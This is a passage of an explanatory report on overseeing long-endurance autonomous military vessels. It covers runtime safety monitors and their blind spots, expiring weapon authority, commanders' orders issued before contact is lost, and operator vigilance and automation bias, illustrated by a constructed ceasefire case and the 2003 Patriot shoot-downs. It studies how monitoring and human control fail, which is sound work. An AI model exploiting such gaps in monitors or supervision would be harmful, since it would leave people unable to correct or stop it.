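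Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, which supports a success rate above about 99.8% under similar conditions. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving ten F-16s and 11 pilots since 2014, most recently in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, counts only one. Even the lowest count shows that a simple monitor can save lives in service.

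The designers gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions. This ranking helped pilots accept the system, and one pilot had warned that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. On an uncrewed vessel, false alarms waste time. A monitor that triggers wrongly once every 1,000 hours on average has a 51% chance of doing so within 30 days. If only a human can return control to the main software, a vessel that makes contact once a day could lose up to a day to each false alarm.

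The Auto GCAS record is weaker evidence for long missions without a crew. The system handles an emergency that lasts seconds, after which the pilot normally flies on. Its requirements also prevent an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. This rule makes sense with a pilot aboard, but an uncrewed ship that followed it would have neither a monitor nor a person to take over after such a failure.

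Unlike terrain, ships also move, so a patrol boat can't rely on a map to avoid them. In 2017, the Air Force Research Laboratory successfully flight-tested a version that also avoids other aircraft, but could not field it without a suitable data link for sharing positions. A patrol boat will meet fishing vessels that don't share their positions, so it must rely on its own sensors.

### Health monitoring and reduced modes

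Health monitoring checks whether the platform's equipment, including its safety monitor, still works. In a common method, each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, and a missing signal indicates a fault. Software can also reject sensor readings that are old or implausible. If a boat's position reading jumps three nautical miles in a minute, the boat would have to be traveling at 180 knots, so the reading must be wrong. A position reading that drifts by half a knot would pass this check, but a comparison with radar or measured depth might reveal the error.

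After detecting a fault, the platform can enter a reduced mode, in which it gives up some functions to protect the rest. A boat with salt on its cameras might keep navigating by radar, pass other vessels at a greater distance and stop identifying targets. The monitor's limits also have to change. If the boat loses half its braking force and the monitor still switches at 590 meters from the boundary, the boat could overshoot it by about 360 meters.

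Backup equipment can fail unnoticed because the platform rarely uses it. Suppose a backup steering system has a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours. By the end of a 90-day deployment, there is a 19% chance that it has failed. If the vessel tests it every day, the chance of an undetected failure never rises above about 0.24%. If a test finds a failure, nobody aboard can repair it, but the vessel can head home while its main steering still works.

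### Why no fallback is always safe

| Fallback | How it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to port | Mechanics can repair the platform | It may lack the fuel or navigation to get there, and an observer may learn where its base is |
| Loiter | It stays available while contact is lost | It burns fuel, and its regular pattern makes it easier to find |
| Anchor | It holds its position with little power | The water may be too deep, or the anchor may drag in a storm |
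| Surface (underwater craft) | It can regain radio contact and a satellite position | Ships may hit it, and observers may see it |
| Shut down | It saves fuel and limits further damage | It drifts and can't avoid traffic |
| Disable weapons only | It can still navigate but can't attack | Engine or steering faults remain, and it may be unable to defend itself |

Shutting down can be among the most dangerous choices at sea, although it seems the most cautious. The collision rules require a ship that can't maneuver to show two red lights at night, and if a complete shutdown also turns off the lights, other crews may not see it. A vessel adrift is also easier for an adversary to board and seize. Drifting for an hour in empty water may do no harm, but in a week a current could carry the vessel into a shipping lane or onto a coast.

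The best fallback depends on the cause, the location and how long the problem lasts. A vessel that loses contact might continue its route for a day with its weapons disabled, then wait in a quiet area that commanders chose before departure. When its fuel falls to a set reserve, it could head for a friendly port other than its home base. For a steering fault, anchoring or waiting for a tow would be better than a long trip through busy waters, which could be the worst choice.

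A vessel can return only if it has kept enough fuel. At 12 knots, a vessel 600 nautical miles from port needs 50 hours to return. If it burns 100 liters an hour and keeps a 20% margin, it has to turn back with 6,000 liters left. At 900 nautical miles, it needs 9,000 liters. A monitor that checks only the next few minutes could approve every leg of a patrol and still let the vessel go too far to return. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the same problem in road vehicles by checking whether each high-level command leaves enough of a limited budget to finish the mission.

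Civil rules won't settle these choices for navies. *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announced a safety code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The code took effect in July 2026 and covers navigation, connectivity and remote operations, but it is voluntary and applies only to cargo ships.

### Weapon authority that expires

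A timer can disable a platform's weapons unless a human regularly renews permission to use them. Each renewal would be an authenticated message that sets an expiry time. When that time passes, a hardware switch would disconnect the firing circuit, but navigation and collision avoidance would keep running. The timer would work even if contact failed, because the platform wouldn't need to receive an order to stop. Some treaty rules apply a similar idea to mines.

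The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a renewal timer, but it does require a system to end an engagement or get more input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The directive sets no maximum time between renewals, so a commander could comply by defining a long period at the start. A renewal timer would therefore be a useful addition for platforms that stay out for weeks.

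The length of each authorization should depend on how often contact fails. Suppose a boat has one scheduled contact a day, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. If authority expires after one missed contact, it will lapse about eight times in 90 days. If it expires after three missed contacts in a row, the chance of any lapse in that period is about 8%. But the boat could then use force under a permission up to three days old. A commander might accept that for defense against incoming missiles and require a much shorter limit for attacks on ships.

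The timer also needs protection from ordinary software faults. It should run on separate hardware, and a restart should leave the weapons disabled until a human renews permission. If the timer relied on a counter that returned to zero during the mission, an expired authorization could look current again.

Even a working timer limits only the age of an authorization. If an enemy crew surrenders an hour after a renewal, the authorization remains valid. The timer also can't stop a missile already in flight unless the missile has its own way to abort.

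### What monitors cannot check

A monitor is most useful when its errors are independent of the main controller's. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action in one mission in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1% of those actions. With independent errors, a dangerous action would get through in one mission in 100,000. If a tenth of the dangerous proposals come from sensor errors that also mislead the monitor, the rate rises to about one in 9,000. A monitor that caught all the other dangerous proposals would lower the rate only to one in 10,000, so a separate sensor would help more than a better monitor.

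A monitor's guarantee, like the proofs by Dennis and colleagues, doesn't hold when its inputs are wrong. Engineers can allow for some input errors by having the monitor check every position the boat might occupy. Suppose the permitted area is a circle with a radius of 20 nautical miles, and an unmeasured current may reach half a knot. After a day without a position fix, the boat could be 12 nautical miles from its estimated position, so the monitor must keep the estimate within eight nautical miles of the center. After 40 hours, the monitor can't guarantee that the boat is inside the area even if the estimate is at the center, so the fallback has to begin before then.

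People can also give a monitor the wrong limits. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. Even correct limits can become outdated during a long mission. If a ceasefire begins on day 12 while the boat is out of contact, its monitor will keep enforcing the limits from day 1, and it may allow an attack that breaks the ceasefire even though it is working as designed.

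Legal judgments are even harder to turn into limits. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A monitor needs a measurable quantity, such as a distance or a count of people. There is no agreed scale for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the advantage depends on the wider battle. Sinking a supply boat near a ferry might be proportionate if the boat carries missiles for an imminent attack, but not if it carries spare uniforms.

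Engineers can still give the monitor simpler limits, such as areas where the platform may never fire or a minimum distance from any passenger vessel. These limits can prevent some clearly unlawful attacks, but an attack can comply with all of them and still be disproportionate. A commander therefore has to judge proportionality, and if the platform is out of contact, that judgment may be days old when the weapon fires.

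## How commanders direct platforms they cannot continuously reach

Before a platform goes out of contact, its commander has to decide what it may do until the next contact. The orders have to anticipate events, and they can become outdated even if the platform's hardware and software work perfectly.

### What the orders contain

Consider a constructed case, not a real mission. A navy sends an underwater vehicle with four torpedoes on a 30-day patrol. The vehicle takes three days to reach its patrol area, stays for 24 days and takes three days to return. It remains submerged between contacts because an enemy could spot its mast. On day 0 the commander gives it these orders:

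| Element | Order |
|---|---|
| Objective | Stop military supplies from reaching an enemy-held island |
| Area | A box of 40 by 20 nautical miles across the main approach |
| Time window | Attack only between day 3 and day 27 |
| Permitted targets | Two classes of enemy naval transport |
| Conditions for aborting | Hold fire if the main sonar fails or the possible position error exceeds two nautical miles |
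| Contact schedule | Raise the mast on days 12 and 24 |

Software can check the area, the time window and the abort conditions against a clock or a sensor. Permitted targets are harder to check because the vehicle has to recognize a ship by its sound. The objective is the hardest to use, though it is the only element that explains why the vehicle is there. If the island surrendered, a human captain who heard the news would see no reason to keep sinking transports, but software that checked only the measurable limits would continue sinking them.

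An abort condition works only if the vehicle can detect the event that triggers it, so a vehicle that is out of contact can follow an order to abort if its sonar fails, but not one to abort if the war ends.

### A ceasefire between contacts

On day 9 the two governments begin a ceasefire. The vehicle can't learn of it until day 12. On day 10 a transport of a class the vehicle is permitted to attack enters the box, and the vehicle sinks it.

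The vehicle has followed every order, and the sinking doesn't clearly count as an unintended engagement, because on day 0 the commander intended to attack ships of that class. By day 10 the commander no longer intended to, but could not send the vehicle new orders.

Different orders could have made the attack less likely, but the mission would have been somewhat less effective. To compare them, we assume that permitted targets come within range at random, once every six days on average, that each attack uses one torpedo, and that halving the area halves the number of targets.

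| Change to the orders | Chance of an attack between days 9 and 12 | Average attacks on a full patrol if the war continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 3.2 |
| Halve the attack area | 22% | 1.9 |
| Make contact every day | Up to 15% | 3.2 |
| Allow one attack between contacts | 14% | 2.0 |
| Lock the weapons seven days after each contact | 0% | 2.2 |

Daily contact increases the risk that the enemy will detect the vehicle. If the enemy has a 0.5% chance of spotting the mast at each contact, the risk of detection during the patrol is 1% with two contacts and 11% with 24. Even with daily contact, the vehicle could still break the ceasefire during the wait of up to a day before its next contact.

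The weapons lock does best here, but it reduces the navy's expected attacks by about a third. Its perfect score depends on when the ceasefire begins. Had the ceasefire begun on day 5, the vehicle would have had a 28% chance of attacking before the lock took effect on day 7, compared with 69% by day 12 without a lock. A three-day lock would be safer, but it would take effect just as the vehicle reached its patrol area, so the vehicle couldn't attack anything before day 12.

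The commander could also require the vehicle to ask permission before each attack. That would have prevented the sinking, but an answer might take half an hour, and a transport moving at 15 knots travels 7.5 nautical miles in that time. A slow underwater vehicle may never catch up. To ask, it also has to raise its mast with an enemy ship close by.

Very low frequency radio partly solves this problem. Large transmitters on shore can send short messages to submarines tens of feet below the surface. A "stop" code would have ended the patrol's attacks on day 9 if the vehicle had received it. A regular "continue" code is safer, because a vehicle that misses it holds fire. But the vehicle would have to stay fairly shallow and trail a long antenna, and an enemy could keep it from firing by jamming the signal.

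Some remedies don't involve the vehicle. Negotiators could delay the start of the ceasefire at sea until day 12, or the navy could warn the other side to keep its ships out of the box until then. A warning would reveal where the vehicle is, which may be acceptable once the fighting is supposed to have stopped.

### How much harm is possible before a human regains control

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US directive on autonomous weapons, treats this problem more generally in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He asks how much damage a system could do after it goes wrong and before a human can correct it. If a person approves each attack, a fault may cause one bad engagement before someone notices. A weapon that chooses its own targets could repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

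A simple version of the idea is

H = the smaller of r × T and W

Here H is the number of wrong engagements, r is the rate at which the system can make them, T is the time until a human regains control, and W is the number of engagements its weapons allow.

An air-defense gun can have a very high r and a very short T. If it engages a target every ten seconds and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the gun, H is about three. A patrol vessel with 16 missiles that mistakes fishing boats for warships can attack five a day, so H is five if a human regains control after one day and 15 after three. The vessel fires its last missile on the fourth day, so H stays at 16 however long it remains out of contact.

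For a platform with long gaps in contact, the number of weapons aboard can be the most dependable limit on the harm it can do. A commander who loads four missiles instead of 16 cuts the number that could be launched in error by three-quarters, even if the software fails in a way that no tester foresaw. But the smaller load also means the vessel can do less of its mission.

Discovering a mistake by an autonomous vessel often takes longer than the interval between contacts. The vessel's report has to contain enough information to reveal the mistake, and someone has to notice it, which is harder after weeks of routine messages. If the vessel sinks five fishing boats and reports them as patrol boats, an operator may have no immediate reason to suspect an error.

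The formula leaves out faults that platforms share. Suppose a navy has 20 boats with four torpedoes each, and each boat has a 1% chance of failing. If the faults are independent, more than two boats will almost never fail together. If all 20 share a single fault with a 1% chance of appearing, the average number of failures is the same, but when the fault appears, all 20 boats fail and can make 80 wrong attacks. Scharre's paper raises this danger, which is a good reason to stagger software updates across the fleet.

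The formula also omits escalation. It counts the sinking on day 10 as one engagement, but that sinking could restart the war, because the other government may not believe that the attack resulted from an outdated order. Scharre also discusses unintended escalation, which is hard to capture in a count of weapons.

H measures how bad a failure could be, not how likely it is. A commander comparing two systems needs both figures, but limiting T and W helps even when testing can't establish how likely a rare failure is.

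### What a human subordinate can notice

Armed forces have long used general orders to direct people they cannot contact. Many Western militaries use mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back about 150 years to the Prussian army. In Australian doctrine, the paper's main example, subordinates have a duty to use their initiative, and mission command is impossible unless they understand the commander's intent.

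That understanding lets a subordinate recognize when an order no longer serves its purpose. In June 1865 the Confederate warship Shenandoah captured more than 20 American whaling ships in the Bering Sea, over two months after the main Confederate army surrendered. Its captain, James Waddell, had seen newspaper reports of the surrender, but also a report that the Confederate president meant to fight on. In August the crew of a British ship told Waddell that the war was over, and he stowed the guns and sailed to England.

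Although nobody had cancelled his orders, Waddell judged that a stranger's news was believable and that it removed the reason for the voyage. The underwater vehicle in the constructed case has no rule for making either judgment. Giving it one would be risky, because an enemy could broadcast false news of a ceasefire to make it hold fire.

However, human judgment doesn't help when no news arrives. On May 7, 1945, the German submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland. The German navy had ordered its submarines to stop attacking three days earlier, but the order had reportedly not reached the boat. A submerged crew with only the day 0 orders could have made the same mistake as the vehicle on day 10.

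People still have an advantage in using weak clues. A human captain might find it odd that a transport was sailing with its lights on and no escort, and hold fire until the next contact with command. An AI system that understood the purpose of its orders might do the same. AI models have become much better at this sort of reasoning, but better reasoning can't supply the information in a message that never arrived. A navy would also have to test how often the system held fire for good reasons and how often an enemy could trick it into holding fire.

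### How old a human decision may be

Three models give different answers to how closely a person should be involved in an attack.

Meaningful human control requires people to keep control of targeting and the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the term in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar position. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarizes the committee's position as a call for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Devitt also quotes a 2012 standard from the philosopher Peter Asaro that requires whoever decides on lethal force to have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. The strictest application would require the underwater vehicle to request permission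 before firing.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that this model is too limiting and that it assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. It could rule out all attacks by a vehicle that can't contact its commander. Supporters can reply that a rule about control is supposed to have this effect. The vehicle could still track transports and report them at its next contact, and a submarine or aircraft in touch with its commander could carry out any attack. This is a good answer if such a platform is nearby, but otherwise the navy has to give up the attack.

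Devitt describes the word "meaningful" as subjective and ambiguous, and Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase allows the requirement to differ between a missile and a month-long patrol, but it doesn't settle how far in advance a person can make the judgement.

Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command instead. They draw on Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, and control is the narrower job of making sure subordinates carry out orders. They argue that people should move from control to command as machines become more capable. The commander would set the purpose and the limits, and the machine would work out the details. On a long patrol, those limits should match what the navy has tested and certified,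 such as the sea conditions the vessel can handle and the types of ship it can identify reliably.

Mission command, however, depends on trust and shared understanding between people, and machines probably can't take part in either. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this. When they compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, they answer "Yes and No" for several of them, arguing that it depends on the machine's task and its role alongside people. This argument works well for navigation. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance boat made by Ocius, which crosses the ocean autonomously but switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. The argument is weaker for attacks, because sea trials can't certify that unintended engagements will be rare enough.

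Devitt's proposed advance control directive is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would similarly agree in advance on what an autonomous system may do when nobody can supervise it in real time. Devitt applies the idea to very slow operations as well as very fast ones, because people can't stay alert and well informed through weeks in which almost nothing happens.

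Before the directive is written, the people responsible would work with the system throughout development, exercises and trials. They would also watch it in simulation at a speed that suits human attention. A 30-day patrol would take an hour at 720 times normal speed, and the simulation could slow down for each encounter with another ship. The commanders would then write explicit limits into the directive without the pressure of an unfolding battle. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

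This would probably produce better orders than a hurried briefing on the pier. However, the people writing a directive can't foresee everything. When a patient's directive doesn't cover a situation, a doctor can ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but nobody aboard the underwater vehicle can do that. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough to meet legal and ethical concerns, and doesn't specify what limits a directive should contain.

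A directive can reduce this weakness by including an expiry date and a default for unforeseen situations, such as holding fire and moving away. The default helps only when the vehicle recognizes that a situation is unforeseen. On day 10 the vehicle would have seen an ordinary transport in the expected place, so only the expiry date would have helped.

A navy could combine the models by recording its orders in a directive, delegating navigation and surveillance under it, and still requiring a recent human decision for each attack. How recent that decision must be remains in dispute. Attacks on moving ships in a war that may end at any time justify a much shorter limit on the decision's age than defense against incoming missiles does. Missile defense leaves no time to ask a human and poses less danger to ships that aren't attacking.

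### The new US Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganizing its forces while these questions remain open. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) on September 30, 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities", which suggests powers over equipment and personnel like those of the Army and Navy. Hegseth wants it to combine procurement and operations so that troops and engineers can adapt drones quickly.

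A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Both report directly to Hegseth. According to Vincent, their November 30 memo sets three nearer deadlines ahead of the October 1, 2027 target for initial capability:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
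| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Send President Trump a nominee for commander |

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). But *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget reconciliation bill that may not pass. Under the memo, Hegseth can partly work around a lack of legislation by delegating powers the department already has.

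Most of what officials have announced concerns buying and organizing drones. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth had placed the Pentagon's uncrewed programs under a single portfolio manager about three months before the speech. West and Strasiser now run that office too, and in October they published an open letter about their plans. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they will measure success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a solution that troops can use at scale. That measure is sensible for small drones that fly for minutes, but it is a poor one for a vessel on a month-long patrol, which takes far longer to test.

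Officials have given much less detail about who would direct a platform once it is at sea. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) describes AutoWarCom as a functional combatant command. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) explains that functional commands handle a type of mission, such as transport, while geographic commands cover a region. AutoWarCom could follow the model of U.S. Special Operations Command, which trains and equips its own forces but leaves regional commanders to direct most of their operations.

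Each service will set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an October 1 memo also orders the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

Two examples suggest that AutoWarCom will mainly supply platforms and trained people, and that regional commanders will give most of the orders. The clearer example is U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean. Its commander, General Francis Donovan, ordered the creation of a separate autonomous warfare command there, according to the Department of War's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*. A military news release from Joint Base San Antonio says this regional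 unit will itself "employ" autonomous and semi-autonomous platforms. The other example is Seahawk's 2026 deployment with a carrier strike group, an existing operational force. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed this division of roles, and AutoWarCom's mission statement promises "persistent combat power", which could mean a larger role.

The division of authority matters more on long patrols because a vessel may cross from one commander's region into another's. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's area, for example, ends at India's western border. A vessel that sailed west across that boundary while out of contact would still be following Indo-Pacific Command's orders. The Pentagon needs to decide before departure who can renew the vessel's permission to use weapons, who can recall it, and whose orders apply if the two commanders disagree.

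## What human supervisors can do over long periods

Commanders can correct an outdated order if the platform is in contact and somebody notices the problem in time. People ashore or on a nearby ship monitor many of today's uncrewed vessels. On a month-long patrol, however, they would spend most of their time watching screens that show no problems, and people are bad at this.

### How attention falls on a quiet watch

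During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length.

In Mackworth's Clock Test, people watched a pointer that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, says that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later studies of many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

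People's ability to detect the signal often hardly changes, but they want stronger evidence before they report anything, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. This habit is hard to train away because a supervisor who has seen 20 quiet days has some reason to dismiss an odd radar contact on day 21.

The evidence from complicated displays is mixed. In one experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance began to decline almost immediately. In others, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Mackworth's 10% is therefore a poor guide to how much a drone operator's performance would fall.

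### Four hours with four vehicles

A closer test comes from the laboratory of Missy Cummings, then at MIT. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), each participant supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software planned the routes and prompted the operator to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Only four targets appeared during the session. Participants sat in groups of three with snacks, phones and internet access, much as they might in a real control room. Hart had complete data for 30 people.

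The required work took up 1.9% of the supervisors' time. They made extra work for themselves, which brought the total to 11%, but were still distracted for 44% of the session. They gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the session and watched it while doing something else for the remaining 22%. The time they spent at full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

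Cummings and colleagues (2013) found in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* that distraction did not always ruin performance in a four-hour simulation. The best participant gave the task her full attention 75% of the time. The runner-up scored only 1% lower. He spent much of the session in a political debate but looked back at the simulation about 42 times an hour. Participants generally reacted faster to the software's prompts as the session went on, even as their attention declined. People can apparently stay good at answering prompts while they get worse at watching for problems that produce no prompt.

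Five participants destroyed no hostile targets, so a navy can't assume that its operators will switch attention as well as the runner-up did. The participants also knew that a camera was filming them and that the best performer could win a $250 gift card, so operators in the fourth week of a patrol may well be less attentive than they were.

### How many platforms one person can handle

The number of platforms one person can supervise is called fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the standard formula:

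FO = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, how long a platform can run before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is interaction time, how long a person needs to restore that performance. If a boat can run for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, the formula gives 55/5 + 1 = 12 boats per operator. The operator helps each boat in turn and returns to the first after exactly an hour.

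That schedule leaves no time to rest or think. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of boats from 12 to about eight.

Boats also don't take turns. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), queues form:

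| Boats per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 1.5 minutes |
| 6 | 48% | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 62% | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 84% | 11 minutes |

The table assumes that the boats have unrelated problems. If a storm or a jammer affects all 12 at once, the last boat waits 55 minutes. At 12 knots it travels 11 nautical miles in that time. With four boats, the last waits 15 minutes.

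Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of ten minutes, the limit in the example falls from 12 boats to four. In an experiment that measured such waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated attack drones. Most of the waiting, 63% in easier sessions and 72% in harder ones, happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that assisted the operator. Only three people used each type of software, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

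One type of software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, which shows that more advice does not always help.

Supervision also depends on how long the operator thinks a robot can run alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes this from how long the robot can actually run alone, and finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate capacity. An operator who thinks the boat in the example can run alone for only 20 minutes will check it too often and can handle just five boats, while one who trusts it for two hours may leave it in trouble for more than an hour.

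The basic formula allows 289 boats per operator if each boat can run alone for a day. Nobody could follow 289 boats closely enough to step in when one was about to make a serious mistake, so the formula is more useful for ruling out large numbers than for justifying them.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Even an attentive supervisor may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubts. This bias is hard to avoid because trusting a reliable system is usually correct.

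Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators too trusting. But the participants were members of the public doing a brief task, so the study can't show how a trained crew's trust changes over a month of correct advice.

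Operators can also lose the skills they need to take over. If a boat needs manual steering once every 500 hours, someone who watches it for eight hours each working day will steer it about once every three months. The situations that require a human are also likely to be difficult, such as navigating a crowded strait with a damaged rudder.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot air-defense system, whose clock error contributed to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

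The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning from a mission in March. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading for the battery. A Patriot crew can't see the aircraft. MIT Technology Review explains that the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, and that the system also sends a coded signal to check whether an aircraft is friendly. The Tornado did not reply. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men aboard the Tornado died.

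*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes how commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F-18 and killing the pilot.

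The safeguard failed because it depended on the director remembering, under pressure, which mode other units were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that unwarranted because the crews had followed their training.

Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by a Pentagon advisory panel, identified three main shortfalls. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defense units shared too little information, and a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust its software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were fighting. The panel recommended more operator control, along with fixes to identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

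The same report called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The system's two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft were few compared with the roughly 41,000 missions coalition aircraft flew in the same period, but they made up two of its 11 engagements. A crew that considered only the low error rate per flight would have trusted the system's alarms too much.

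Hawley traces the problem to the 1970s. The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Targets are more ambiguous at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the mode. Attitudes changed after the 1991 war, when many saw the Patriot as a triumph. Hawley warned about overreliance in 1992 but "got nowhere".

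After the shoot-downs, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators of a vessel on a long patrol would have to stay alert through weeks of boredom.

### Measuring how much a supervisor contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure a supervisor's influence. Their measure uses entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. For a weapon that recommends whether to attack, the human's share of responsibility for the outcome is

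Resp = H(Z|Y)/H(Z)

Z is the final outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the software's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the recommendation always predicts the outcome, the human has added nothing and the share is zero.

Suppose the software recommends an attack in half of all cases, and the operator overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often:

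| Recommendations overridden | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

Douer and Meyer then model a rational operator who has independent information about each target. If the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. An operator with full authority to say no can therefore have almost no effect on what happens. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to UN talks, which similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment.

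The assumption that a supervisor has independent information is optimistic for a remote platform. A supervisor ashore who sees only the boat's images and labels has the same weakness as an onboard monitor that shares the boat's sensors. A satellite image or a ship's radio broadcast could give the supervisor an independent basis for disagreeing with the boat's labels.

The measure is a limited guide to good supervision because it counts how much an operator influences decisions, however good or bad they are. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. The measure also gives little credit for preventing a rare disaster. An operator who overrides one recommendation in 1,000 scores about 1%, even if following that recommendation would have sunk a ferry.

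Because the model also ignores time, Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring approval for each attack can give the human the same share of responsibility as allowing only a veto. But the two differ a great deal on a long watch. Hart's participants were distracted for 44% of the session. If an operator is looking away, an attack will proceed under a veto rule but not under one that requires approval.

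### Which remedies help

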